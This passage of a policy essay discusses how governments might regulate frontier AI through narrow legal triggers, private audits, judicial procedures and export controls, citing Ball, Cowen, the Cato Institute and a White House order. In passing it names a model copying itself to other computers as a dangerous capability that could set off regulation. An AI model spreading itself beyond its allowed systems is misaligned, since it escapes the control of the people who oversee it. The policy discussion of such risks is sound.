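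Narrow triggers limit what officials can use a power for. A law might apply only when tests show that a model can copy itself to other computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. This would protect a start-up with a large but harmless model better than a limit on computing power would. But a regulator could then miss a danger nobody had thought to list.

Security agencies would not have to inspect developers if private institutions did, as Ball proposes. In its comments on one such bill, the Cato Institute warns that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice if courts and government buyers expect companies to follow them. Auditors with a reason to be aggressive might then push developers to suppress lawful speech. The institute suggests keeping the standards content-neutral and limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms.

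The interference that Tyler Cowen recommends and Ball supports would give governments some actual control as well as "the feeling of control." The feeling matters because officials who believe they can respond to a danger have less reason to seize the technology. Cowen asks for both, and offering only the feeling would be reckless because the danger from AI might be real.

None of these safeguards helps if officials can avoid them by using a different power. The White House's order on frontier AI stated that it did not create a licensing system, and officials then restricted Anthropic's models under export controls that the company had not expected them to use. If Congress created a procedure with judges and expiry dates but left the export controls unchanged, an impatient official could use those controls to avoid going before a judge.
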